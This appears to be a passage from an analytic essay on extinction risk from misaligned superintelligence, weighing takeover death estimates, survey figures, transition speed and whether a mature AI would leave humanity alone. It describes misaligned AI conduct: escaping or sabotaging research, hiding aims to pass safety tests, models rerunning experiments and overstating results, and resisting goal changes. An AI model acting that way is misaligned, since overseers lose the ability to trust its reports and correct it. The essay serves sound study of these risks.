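Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Averaged across outcomes, the estimate is that about 30% of people would die. Half of that comes from extinction, and the rest comes about equally from cases where many people die and cases where fewer do.

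The 25% estimate of the chance of mass death depends heavily on the 85% chance assigned to such a motive. The reader who put that chance at no more than 10–15% would get around 90% from the same calculation.

People could also starve without a takeover and without anyone meaning to kill them. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how this might happen. In its scenario, language models take over business correspondence, and humanoid robots become common. People grow fond of the robots, and more and more places give the robots legal rights. In 2030, robots start to join the workforce as legal persons. Before long they do most of the world's producing and buying, so the economy mainly serves machines, and robots also outnumber human voters.

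In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels and other equipment then becomes more profitable than growing food. Pollution that doesn't harm machines gets worse. People protest, but they have little money and few votes, and the machines kill those who turn to violence. Most of the others die within a few years after farming stops worldwide.

Land rents could push people out this way, as the earlier example of machines outbidding a human for land showed. The politics are less convincing, because almost every region would have to give up its farms, and a country that protected its farmland and could defend its borders would keep its people alive. It is also odd that robots people valued as patient, attentive friends should care so little whether those people ate. But the story does show that extinction would not require a goal of causing it, the first item on Vermeer's list.

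Critch and Tsimerman classify every way that all or nearly all humans could be killed according to who intends it: nobody, states, institutions such as companies, individuals, or the AI itself. Humans intend the killing in three of these five categories. In one of their stories, for example, countries use armies of drones to guard their borders under fixed rules for retaliation, and small violations set off a world war that political leaders find very hard to stop.

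### A wish to harm

An AI system might have goals that it could achieve only by killing people or drastically changing them, though few researchers expect one to hate people. Training data and tasks heavily involve people, so a system could develop preferences about humans in particular. For example, it might rewire everyone's brains so that they approve of it. Greenblatt counts such rewiring as death if it turns someone into an extremely different person without their consent.

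He thinks such goals are unlikely, partly because a system that reflected on its preferences would probably end up caring about something less specific than the condition of people alive today. He puts the chance of many deaths from this cause at 8% and of extinction at 4%.

Levin doubts that a rogue superintelligence would be as rational as Greenblatt assumes. When current systems defy people, they have often slipped into a hallucinating or openly malicious persona. A superintelligence might similarly kill people even when this badly harmed its own interests, so calculations of what it would lose by sparing them would not reliably predict its behaviour. But such a system might also struggle to carry out a long, secret plan, so this behaviour would be most dangerous once it was already in control.

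### Greenblatt's combined estimate

All of Greenblatt's figures assume that misaligned AI systems have taken over or will do so.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 30% |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | 5% | 25% |
| A wish to harm | 4% | no separate figure |
| All causes | 25% | 50% |

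The three separate chances of extinction add up to 24%, or to about 22% if the causes are independent and can overlap. Greenblatt puts the total at around 25%, which is close enough given that all of these figures are rough guesses. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. The total is therefore

(0.25 × 100%) + (0.75 × 35%) = 51%

or roughly half of the people now alive, about four billion.

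By extinction he means that every human has died within 300 years of the takeover and because of it.

His definition of takeover also excludes cases in which AI systems gain power by trading with people and largely keep their side of the deals. The story of the robots that buy up the farmland might therefore not count as a takeover. A war that human leaders started would not count either. Deaths from these causes would be in addition to his estimate.

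Greenblatt doesn't think it matters much for most decisions whether the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90%, because a takeover would leave people powerless and probably make the future much worse either way. This is reasonable advice for deciding whether to prevent a takeover, but it is less helpful for planning what to do if one can't be prevented, since shelters, food stores and deals with AI systems are much more useful if many people could survive.

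### Few deaths or nearly everyone?

Greenblatt's 50% is an average, and Levin thinks outcomes anywhere near it are unlikely. His own estimates cover every way in which superintelligence might turn out, with or without a takeover:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of people die | 63% |
| Between 1% and 99% die | 8% |
| Everyone dies, or a tiny remnant lives on as if in a zoo | 29% |

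Levin gives several reasons for expecting so little in between. People would fight back rather than wait while the oceans heated up, and either they would defeat the system or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. Societies also tend to withstand strain until something fails. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic, but the death rate can jump more than tenfold once they are overwhelmed. He compares this pattern to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share.

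The argument about resistance is strongest for a young system, which people could still damage. A mature system might have disarmed people long before the oceans warmed. The comparison with airliners is weaker because everyone on a plane is in the same crash, while people are spread across the world. Vermeer's team found that a full nuclear war would probably kill an enormous number of people but leave survivors, the kind of outcome Levin considers rare.

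If there is a takeover, Levin expects about 89% of people to die. One can reproduce this figure by treating the last two rows of the table as the takeovers, which make up 37% of all cases, and assuming that half of humanity dies in the middle row:

(0.29 + 0.04) / 0.37 = 0.89

This calculation excludes takeovers that kill hardly anyone. If a further 13% of all cases were takeovers of this kind, the average would fall to 66%, much closer to Greenblatt's figure. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether an AI system could, or would choose to, seize power without killing many people.

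Yudkowsky and Soares go further than Levin. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They would put the chance that it has a useful motive to spare people close to zero, because they expect any concern it has for humans to be of the wrong kind. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds that their argument depends on unresolved questions. Greenblatt finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. Christiano is more cautious than Yudkowsky and Soares. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and says that "most people could die" as a result.

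Other sceptics doubt that there will be a takeover at all. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, considers AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his estimate as below 0.01%. Someone who shared LeCun's view could accept all of Greenblatt's figures without worrying, because a 0.01% chance of a takeover and a 25% chance that a takeover would cause extinction would make the risk 1 in 40,000. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* is a sceptical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

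### What the surveys asked

Surveys of AI researchers have produced widely quoted figures, but the results depend on the question asked. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, some of whom gave a probability for AI progress "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered that question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Even without the most extreme tenth of the answers, responses ranged from 0% to 70%.

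The question sets no time limit and combines extinction with disempowerment, so 5% is not the median researcher's estimate of extinction. The 5% figure seems fairly robust to changes in wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey describes four versions of the question, three with a median of 5% and one with a median of 10%. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

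*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives a very different impression. It analyses a survey of 4,260 researchers, conducted in June and July 2024, that included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named problems of alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. In the same survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

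These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all, because a number obscures how unsure researchers are and asking for one implies that they have special knowledge of the future. Their own question shows what people think about most, but not how likely they think a catastrophe is. Fewer than one in twelve of the people they invited completed the survey, so respondents' views may not be typical.

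People who work on these risks give higher figures. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in that field, the median estimate was a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, though at least one put extinction alone below 10%. People who find the danger convincing are more likely to work on it, which biases the result upwards. Familiarity with the arguments may also matter, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts have had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety. Neither group is neutral, and one can't simply average their estimates.

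More than half of the AI researchers questioned in a survey reported in November 2026 wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This doesn't show how likely they think extinction is, because someone could hold that view over a 2% risk of extinction or over lost jobs.

Estimates from AI systems do not provide an independent check. When Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question, their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied far less than the researchers' had. At least 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models were probably repeating published opinion.

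### How much weight the numbers can bear

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at over 10% within the next decade. The post drew wide attention, and Shendruk (2026) responded in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that no data support such figures. Such figures also easily lose their original meaning. Her article restates Hubinger's forecast as one for 2030, although a decade from the post would end in 2036. Lists of extinction estimates often include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, but he told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could cover much besides extinction.

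Shendruk is right that nobody has measured these probabilities. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is making "a wild guess". Weather forecasters can check thousands of predictions against what happened, but nobody can do that for human extinction. Good forecasts about the pace of AI progress would show only that someone understood one part of the problem. Forecasters with strong records on other questions and specialists in the relevant fields give estimates that differ by roughly a factor of ten.

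Guesses can still be more or less consistent with each other. A lasting misaligned takeover would count as permanent disempowerment even if everyone survived, so a researcher who gave 5% in the 2023 survey should give such a takeover a probability of at most 5%. If that researcher also accepted Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after a takeover, the chance of extinction from a takeover would be at most 1.25%. For someone who gave 25%, the specialists' median, the limit would be about 6%. Levin thinks most takeovers would end in extinction or something close to it, which would raise the two limits to about 4% and 20%.

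## Is a fast transition safer than a slow one?

Most estimates of extinction risk don't account for how long the transition would take. A short transition leaves less time for something to go wrong, but also less time to prepare for the most dangerous moments.

### State risks and step risks

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom separated two kinds of risk. A state risk comes from being in a dangerous condition and grows with the time spent in it, like the risk that an asteroid will hit a planet with no defences. A step risk comes from making a change, however long it takes. For example, running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the risk of stepping on a mine.

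A faster transition reduces state risks but can raise step risks by leaving less time to prepare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year of the transition carries a 3% risk of extinction, and that the transition ends with a dangerous step, such as handing the power grid over to machines. With no preparation, that step would carry a 40% risk, and every three years of preparation would halve that risk.

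| Length of transition | State risk | Step risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 32% | 34% |
| 3 years | 9% | 20% | 27% |
| 6 years | 17% | 10% | 25% |
| 10 years | 26% | 4% | 29% |
| 20 years | 46% | 0.4% | 46% |

The best length here is a little over five years. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the same two risks. Waiting another year makes sense as long as it raises the chance of a safe step by a larger percentage than the yearly state risk, which is 3% here. Between the third and fourth years that chance rises from 80% to 84%, a gain of about 5%. Between the sixth and seventh it rises from 90% to 92%, a gain of only about 2%, which is less than the risk of waiting.

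Binder was surprised by how easily a step risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that selfish actors would take bigger gambles, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the total risk.

### Can faster growth lower the total risk?

In 2020 Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not rich enough to spend much on safety. If so, faster growth would raise the risk at first but lower it in the long run. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives two reasons for expecting this.

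First, faster growth means humanity spends less time at each level of technology. Suppose it must pass through one level with a 1% yearly risk and another with a 4% yearly risk before reaching a safe one. If it spends ten years at each, the total risk is about 40%. If it spends five, the total is about 22%, even though it reaches the more dangerous level sooner.

The second is that richer societies will give up more income for safety. Risk could therefore rise and then fall as wealth grows, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) add that stagnation is not safe once any risky technology exists. They find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

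The argument is weaker for superintelligence than for technology in general, because it concerns growth that speeds up every field equally, including defences. A race to build better AI could advance AI faster than defences. The example also assumes that danger depends on how long is spent at a given level. If each advance carries its own risk, moving faster does not avoid it. The argument also holds only if there is a safe level to reach, and Aschenbrenner found that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and research quickly becomes less productive.

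Greater wealth may not lead to greater safety either. In a discussion of the original paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of conquest can lead states to spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. This seems especially relevant to AI, because companies and governments already compete to build it.

The economist Charles Jones asked a related question in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). How long should a planner run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction? The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. For illustration, let AI raise incomes by 10% a year at a 1% yearly risk, and let a year of life at today's income be worth 6 units. The planner chooses the number of years T that gives the highest value of

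e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T)

The calculation combines the chance of survival with the value of a year of life at the income reached. The best choice is 40 years, with a 33% risk of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster, so that the value of a year of life becomes 7 − e^(−0.1T), where T is the number of years, the best choice is about four and a half years, with a 4% risk.

In this calculation, a faster transition lowers the total extinction risk if it does not raise the yearly risk. Growth of 10% a year makes people about 55 times richer in 40 years. Growth of 20% a year would do the same in 20 years and cut the extinction risk from 33% to 18%.

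*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) finds that a planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce extinction risk, and might give up the technology if the risk could not be eliminated. The exception is when the value of a year of life has no upper limit, as in the 40-year case above. In the other case, a year can never be worth more than 7 units, so even unlimited wealth would not justify a one-off risk above one in seven.

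### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts ordinary death as the main danger of waiting. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. If people now have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400, launching it now raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%.

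Waiting can still be better than launching at once, because safety research lowers the risk. In Bostrom's basic model the best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of catastrophe from launching today, and r is the rate at which that risk falls. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 2.5% before a successful launch and m₁ = 0.07% after it. If the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero. The table applies the formula to several cases.

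| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no delay | no delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | no delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | no delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Delays tend to be short when safety research is very slow, because waiting gains little, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon done. The risks at launch are still high. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch under the formula is when it has dropped to 19%.

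The model probably overestimates the loss from a short delay. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. He assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which matches a remaining life expectancy of 40 years but is about three times the present rate. At 0.8%, the 2.6-year delay in the table becomes a little over four years.

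A bigger limitation is that Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive. Someone who wanted only to prevent human extinction would weigh the launch risk against other extinction risks. If those other risks came to 0.1% a year, and the launch risk started at 50% and fell by 10% a year, the best wait under Binder's rule would be about 38 years instead of nine. Bostrom leaves that perspective for future work. He wrote in reply to a reader of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. Häggström's *Full speed ahead* calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

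Bostrom's more detailed model lets the pace of safety research vary. He expects it to be fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use its help. The best plan is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth": reaching AGI quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

This plan relies heavily on the pause going well. In the model, only the launch can cause a catastrophe, but a misaligned system might escape or sabotage research while people were still studying it. Bostrom adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its real risk. A system that recognised the tests and hid its aims would pass far more often than its real risk warrants.

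### What speed would change

The clearest state risk during the transition comes from the period when a system still has a use for Earth's land and energy. By the earlier estimates, farmland would become unimportant to the system after five to six doublings. That would take more than five years at one doubling a year, or about four months at one every three weeks. Faster growth would also put the system beyond human attack sooner, which would weaken its reason to strike first.

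A shorter transition is safer only if the danger depends on how long the transition lasts. A 5% risk in each year would total about 25% over five and a half years and less than 2% over four months. But a 5% risk in each doubling would total about 25% at either speed, because the machines would go through the same doublings, building the same mines and taking over the same power stations.

People would also have less time to correct mistakes. Suppose the system's goals have a hidden flaw, and people have a 50% chance of finding and fixing it in any one year. They would have a 98% chance of doing so in five and a half years but only a 21% chance in four months.

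Bargaining takes time too. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side needs 1,667 trades before it has gained more than it could by attacking. At one trade a day, that takes about four and a half years. Four months would allow only about 120 trades, worth 360 to each side, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack. A rapid shift in power also gives people more reason to attack first.

The best pace therefore probably changes during the transition. People gain most from going slowly while they can still inspect and correct the system. They might prefer a fast transition once the system no longer needs them but still needs Earth. By then, though, a misaligned system would be setting the pace, so people have their best chance to influence the pace early, when going slowly helps most.

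### How fast AI research is moving now

The most detailed public evidence on the current pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

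The main published measure of the acceleration is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. The benchmarks also provide little evidence about performance on messy tasks with no clear answer.

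Doubling the pace of progress would require speeding up researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the speed-up in three steps:

1. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute. If only algorithms improve faster, they must do so about two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the work, so researchers must work about four to nine times as fast.
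3. Good ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones, which may raise today's figure to about ten.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits, though people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. The second step is also sensitive to its assumption: if researchers' work mattered twice as much as compute, the range would be about three to five instead of four to nine. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, but adds that simply extrapolating the acceleration gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

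In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could complete a research project alone. It gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialised chips. Each model had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers, which the model had never seen. Adjusted for the extra training time it needed, Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

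Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and they overstated the results in their write-ups. Newer models that probably had the human paper in their training data still didn't fully match it.

This is one task, and newer models have already overtaken the two models in the main test. The task also measures something different from METR's assessment. AI can greatly speed up a company's research while people still choose the questions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes much the same division, in which Claude matches or beats skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals.

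AI could make a fast transition safer if it sped up safety research as much as everything else. But if people had to check every result for misleadingly optimistic reporting, they could get trustworthy findings only as fast as they could check them. A developer can measure a gain in capability with a benchmark, but may not notice that a safety method has failed until much later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure as well.

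### The option of not starting

In mkualquiera's best case, people avoid the transition by keeping AI below the level at which it can improve itself. If METR is right that AI already does much to speed up its own development, this would now mean stopping a process that has begun. People could still set a higher limit, for example by stopping short of systems that choose and run research projects without human direction.

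Governments might agree to such a limit out of self-interest. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. Their choices depend on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is and how bad a loss of control would be. Four situations can result:

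| Situation | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Trust | Both pause if each trusts the other to, but otherwise both race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the state behind it races |
| Preemption | Both race |

A simplified calculation shows how the balance between racing and pausing can shift. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing 0 and catastrophe −C, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, the figure Roussel and colleagues use. If two equal states both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If a state that broke the pause would always finish first, breaking it would be worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Pausing is therefore worth more if C is above about 2.3, meaning that catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning is good.

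Most people would presumably consider extinction far worse than that. But if one state expected the other to race anyway, it would race too, because pausing would lose the contest without preventing the danger. This is the Trust situation, in which the obstacle is fear of the other side. The result also depends on how likely leaders think catastrophe is. If they put the risk at 5%, C would have to be above 9. Roussel and colleagues think conditions for a moratorium are limited today but improving, and cite expert statements and opinion polls as signs of rising concern, though polls are weak evidence of what governments would do in a race.

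Even states that wanted a moratorium would need a way to verify it. Bostrom warns that research could move underground or to less cooperative countries, that an exemption for national security could shift it into the military, and that strict enforcement could require an oppressive system of control. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, it could also make the eventual transition faster, because developers could make a sudden leap when the pause ended.

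He thinks a pause in which a leading developer uses up its lead on safety work would avoid many of these problems. The pause would end by itself when a rival caught up. At present, however, any such lead is only a few months.

A moratorium would also delay the benefits. If superintelligence could immediately end all deaths, each year of delay would mean about 62 million preventable deaths. A one-year pause would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, because that would save about 82 million people on average. A permanent ban is harder to justify by this measure. Avoiding a 25% risk of extinction would save about two billion people on average, but about that many would die in 33 years at today's death rate. Anyone who also counts future generations could reasonably accept a much longer delay.

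## Would the danger end once the superintelligence had matured?

The best pace for the transition matters less if the state that follows is dangerous too. On the separation view, that state would be safe because a mature superintelligence could get what it wanted elsewhere. It would stay safe only as long as four conditions held:

- the system does not want what humans use;
- humans pose no threat to it;
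- no rival AI upsets the arrangement;
- the system's later growth does not reach back to Earth.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each condition has a 0.1% chance of failing in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one will fail within 175 years is then more than 50%.

### Would a more intelligent system want different things?

mkualquiera argues that higher intelligence typically comes to value different resources. Bacteria "value" carbon, for example, while humans value money, love and internet memes. If so, a superintelligence might lose interest in farmland and iron as it matured. A reader replied that satisfying people's higher aims has so far taken vast amounts of farming and strip-mining.

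The history of iron suggests that new wants mostly add to old ones. Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, cite an estimate that the world produced about half a million tons of pig iron around 1800 and half a billion tons of steel in 1994. Production grew a thousandfold while the population grew about sixfold. People who enjoy memes still eat, and the servers that store the memes need metal and electricity. This is imperfect evidence about machines, because people became richer over those two centuries rather than more intelligent, and a machine has no body to feed.

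Better technology could even make ordinary resources more valuable to a system. In Mohseni's model, κ (kappa) is how much of its goal an AI achieves with each unit of resources, and α (alpha), between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to human welfare. Suppose that the AI neither needs nor fears people, and that one more unit of resources would raise human welfare by 1. The AI leaves them that unit only if

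α > (1 − α) × κ

α has to be above 0.5 if κ is 1, above 0.9 if κ is 9, and above 0.99 if κ is 99. Mohseni concludes that if an AI's goals are insatiable, people will stay as well off as they were before AI only if its alignment becomes nearly perfect as its capability grows.

That is a higher standard than survival, and it depends on what the AI can do with each unit of resources rather than on how many units it has. An AI that spread to other stars would give up a smaller share of its wealth by sparing Earth, but one that learned to do more with a tonne of rock would have more reason to take Earth's.

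mkualquiera answered the reader by pointing out that many organisms survive even brutal forms of farming, and suggested that people should become as adaptable. But weeds and rats live on whatever farmers fail to protect from them. People in that position would be surviving at the edges of the machine economy, which is not separation.

Uncontacted peoples, one of mkualquiera's examples of islands, show how isolation can fail to protect people. PBS's *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* (2025) reports that the rights organisation Survival International has identified at least 196 such groups and estimates that logging threatens nearly 65% of them, mining about 40% and agribusiness around 20%. Loggers and miners still want the timber and ore on these groups' land even though they can find both in many other places, just as a superintelligence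 could find matter elsewhere.

### Would people have to live under guard?

People could threaten a mature system mainly by building a second superintelligence. mkualquiera's version of separation would therefore require them to promise not to.

A promise by humans not to build a rival superintelligence would probably not be enough. People would still know how to build one, and their descendants could break the promise. If the system planned for a million years and accepted a 1% chance that people would build a rival in that time, the annual chance would have to average no more than about one in 100 million. To keep it that low, the system would have to monitor people's research and computers indefinitely, or deny them the technology they would need.

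The mature superintelligence could keep a fairly light guard against new rivals. It might have much of the Sun's output, while a rival would start with Earth's power grid, so it would only have to notice the rival before the rival grew. Large data centres would be easy to find, but a young rival would have good reason to hide, perhaps by spreading itself across many ordinary computers. The mature superintelligence would also have to restrict travel into space, where people could build things out of its sight.

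This would be guarded confinement rather than separation. People might govern themselves, but only within limits they could not change. In the comments, mkualquiera describes a similar arrangement in which the system monitors human activity, enforces boundaries and might look after people much as humans maintain wildlife preserves.

### Rivals among the machines

Even if people never built a rival, the system's own copies could become rivals, because copies that spent centuries around different stars might develop different aims. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that intelligence does not automatically bring skill at bargaining. Capable agents may still fight for the same reasons states do, or because they have different ideas of fairness.

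*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that AI systems might be better than people at avoiding needless escalation. But it also predicts new kinds of conflict, including sophisticated coercion and extortion, with some threats that could target humans directly. If one system cared about people, its rivals could gain by threatening those people. In Thompson's model, competition between AI systems protects people who can take their work elsewhere, but a mature system would have no use for that work.

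Less considerate systems could also take over gradually, without fighting. Mohseni finds that when variants that keep more resources spread faster, aligned variants last only if something reliably punishes the others. Suppose that one system in a million ignores human needs and that such systems grow 0.1% faster per cycle. They would make up half of all systems after about 14,000 cycles. That is slow, but the mature state should last far longer. People could be in danger well before these systems reach half, because in Lo and Zhao's model the human population avoids decline only if enough systems help it.

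### Could growth in space reach back to Earth?

Elvis and Milligan estimate that an eighth of the asteroid belt's iron would be more than a million times Earth's known reserves. If a space economy grew by 3.5% a year, doubling every 20 years, it would still reach that eighth in about 400 years. It would use up the rest in another 60, because three more doublings take an eighth to a quarter, a half and then everything. If the economy doubled every year, it would reach an eighth in about 20 years and use up the rest in three more.

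Elvis and Milligan suggest that humanity should leave seven-eighths of the solar system's usable material as wilderness while growth remains exponential. They want people to agree on this before anyone has an interest in breaking the limit. A superintelligence could adopt a similar rule, but a misaligned one might see no reason to.

By their figures, Earth has about 2,000 times the mass of the whole asteroid belt. Once a machine economy had used up the belt, much of the remaining solid matter would be in the rocky planets, and about half of that is Earth. The other three planets could supply about 11 more doublings, and Earth would then add only one. A system that cared slightly about people might give up that last doubling, but an indifferent one would have no reason to. Growth could also harm people without using Earth's matter, if collectors around the Sun blocked sunlight.

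Human growth could also end the arrangement, because the waste-heat limit that Balbi and Lingam calculated applies to people as well as machines. People left alone on Earth would eventually have to stop increasing their energy use or move industry into space, where the machines would already be.

### What other species can tell us

Brennan-Marquez, in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, gives a more hopeful argument from ecology. Powerful agents with different goals, it runs, usually settle into one of three peaceful patterns:

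- **Mutualism.** Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away and find it easier to catch rodents near the monkeys.
- **Avoidance.** People and jellyfish can hurt each other, but a swimmer finds it easier to move away than to wipe out jellyfish.
- **Indifference.** People hardly ever think about plankton.

Brennan-Marquez adds that greater capability makes it easier to destroy others, but also easier to avoid them or cooperate with them. Greater capability alone is therefore no reason to expect more catastrophes than in the past.

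How well humanity might fare depends largely on which species we compare it to. People have little use for the places where jellyfish and plankton live, so large animals on land suited to farming might be a better comparison. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests comparing AI to an invasive species, because developers design it to do what humans do. When an invader has large advantages, the native species usually ends up in a smaller role, if it survives at all.

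The argument for avoidance also relies on the weaker side's ability to seriously harm the stronger side in a fight. People could do this early in the transition but probably not against a mature system. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) notes that lasting coexistence in nature is rarely unconditional. It is more likely when both sides gain and each can punish the other or leave. Once the system has matured, people might have nothing to offer it, no way to punish it and nowhere to go.

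Indifference can be deadly, as Brennan-Marquez acknowledges. The Bramble Cay melomys, a small rodent, lived only on one low coral island off northern Australia. Seawater repeatedly flooded the island and killed most of its plants. Nobody has seen a melomys since 2009, and the Australian government declared it extinct in 2019. Rising seas from global warming probably caused the extinction. Most of the people whose cars and power stations warmed the planet had never heard of the animal, and none of them gained anything from its death.

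The extinction of the melomys does not show that indifference usually leads to extinction, and most of the species that people ignore still exist. But humanity lives on only one planet, as the melomys lived on only one island, so no population elsewhere would survive if that habitat were destroyed.

### Would a superintelligence end up doing nothing?

A mature system might also be harmless because it had stopped pursuing any goal. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, imagines a program that slides numbered blocks into order. It scores 100 points for finishing, minus one for each move, and the best possible score is 98. If the program can rewrite its scoring rule, it can give itself an infinite score without moving a block and then has no reason to do anything more. Menezes argues that any human-designed superintelligence will eventually find a way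 to do this, whatever safeguards its designers add.

Even if this is right, it offers no protection during the transition. A system could be intelligent enough to be dangerous but not yet able to get past its safeguards, so Menezes concludes that better safeguards would make it more dangerous. The system might also start an evolutionary process before it became inert, and the systems that evolved would put their own survival first. Developers could have the same effect, since a company would presumably replace a system that stopped working with one that kept going.

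It is also doubtful that most systems would rewrite their goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show that this depends on how a system evaluates its future:

| Type of agent | How it evaluates the future | What it does if it can rewrite itself |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have then | Adopts a goal that is always satisfied |
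| Ignorant | By its present goal, without foreseeing how a rewrite would change its behaviour | May damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | By its present goal, foreseeing the effects of a rewrite | Keeps its goal and resists changes to it |

Omohundro's chess robot, which protects its goal, is a realistic agent. A hedonistic chess program would permanently set its score to the maximum if it found a way to do so. Its only goal might then be to survive so that it could keep receiving that score, which would make it hard to stop.

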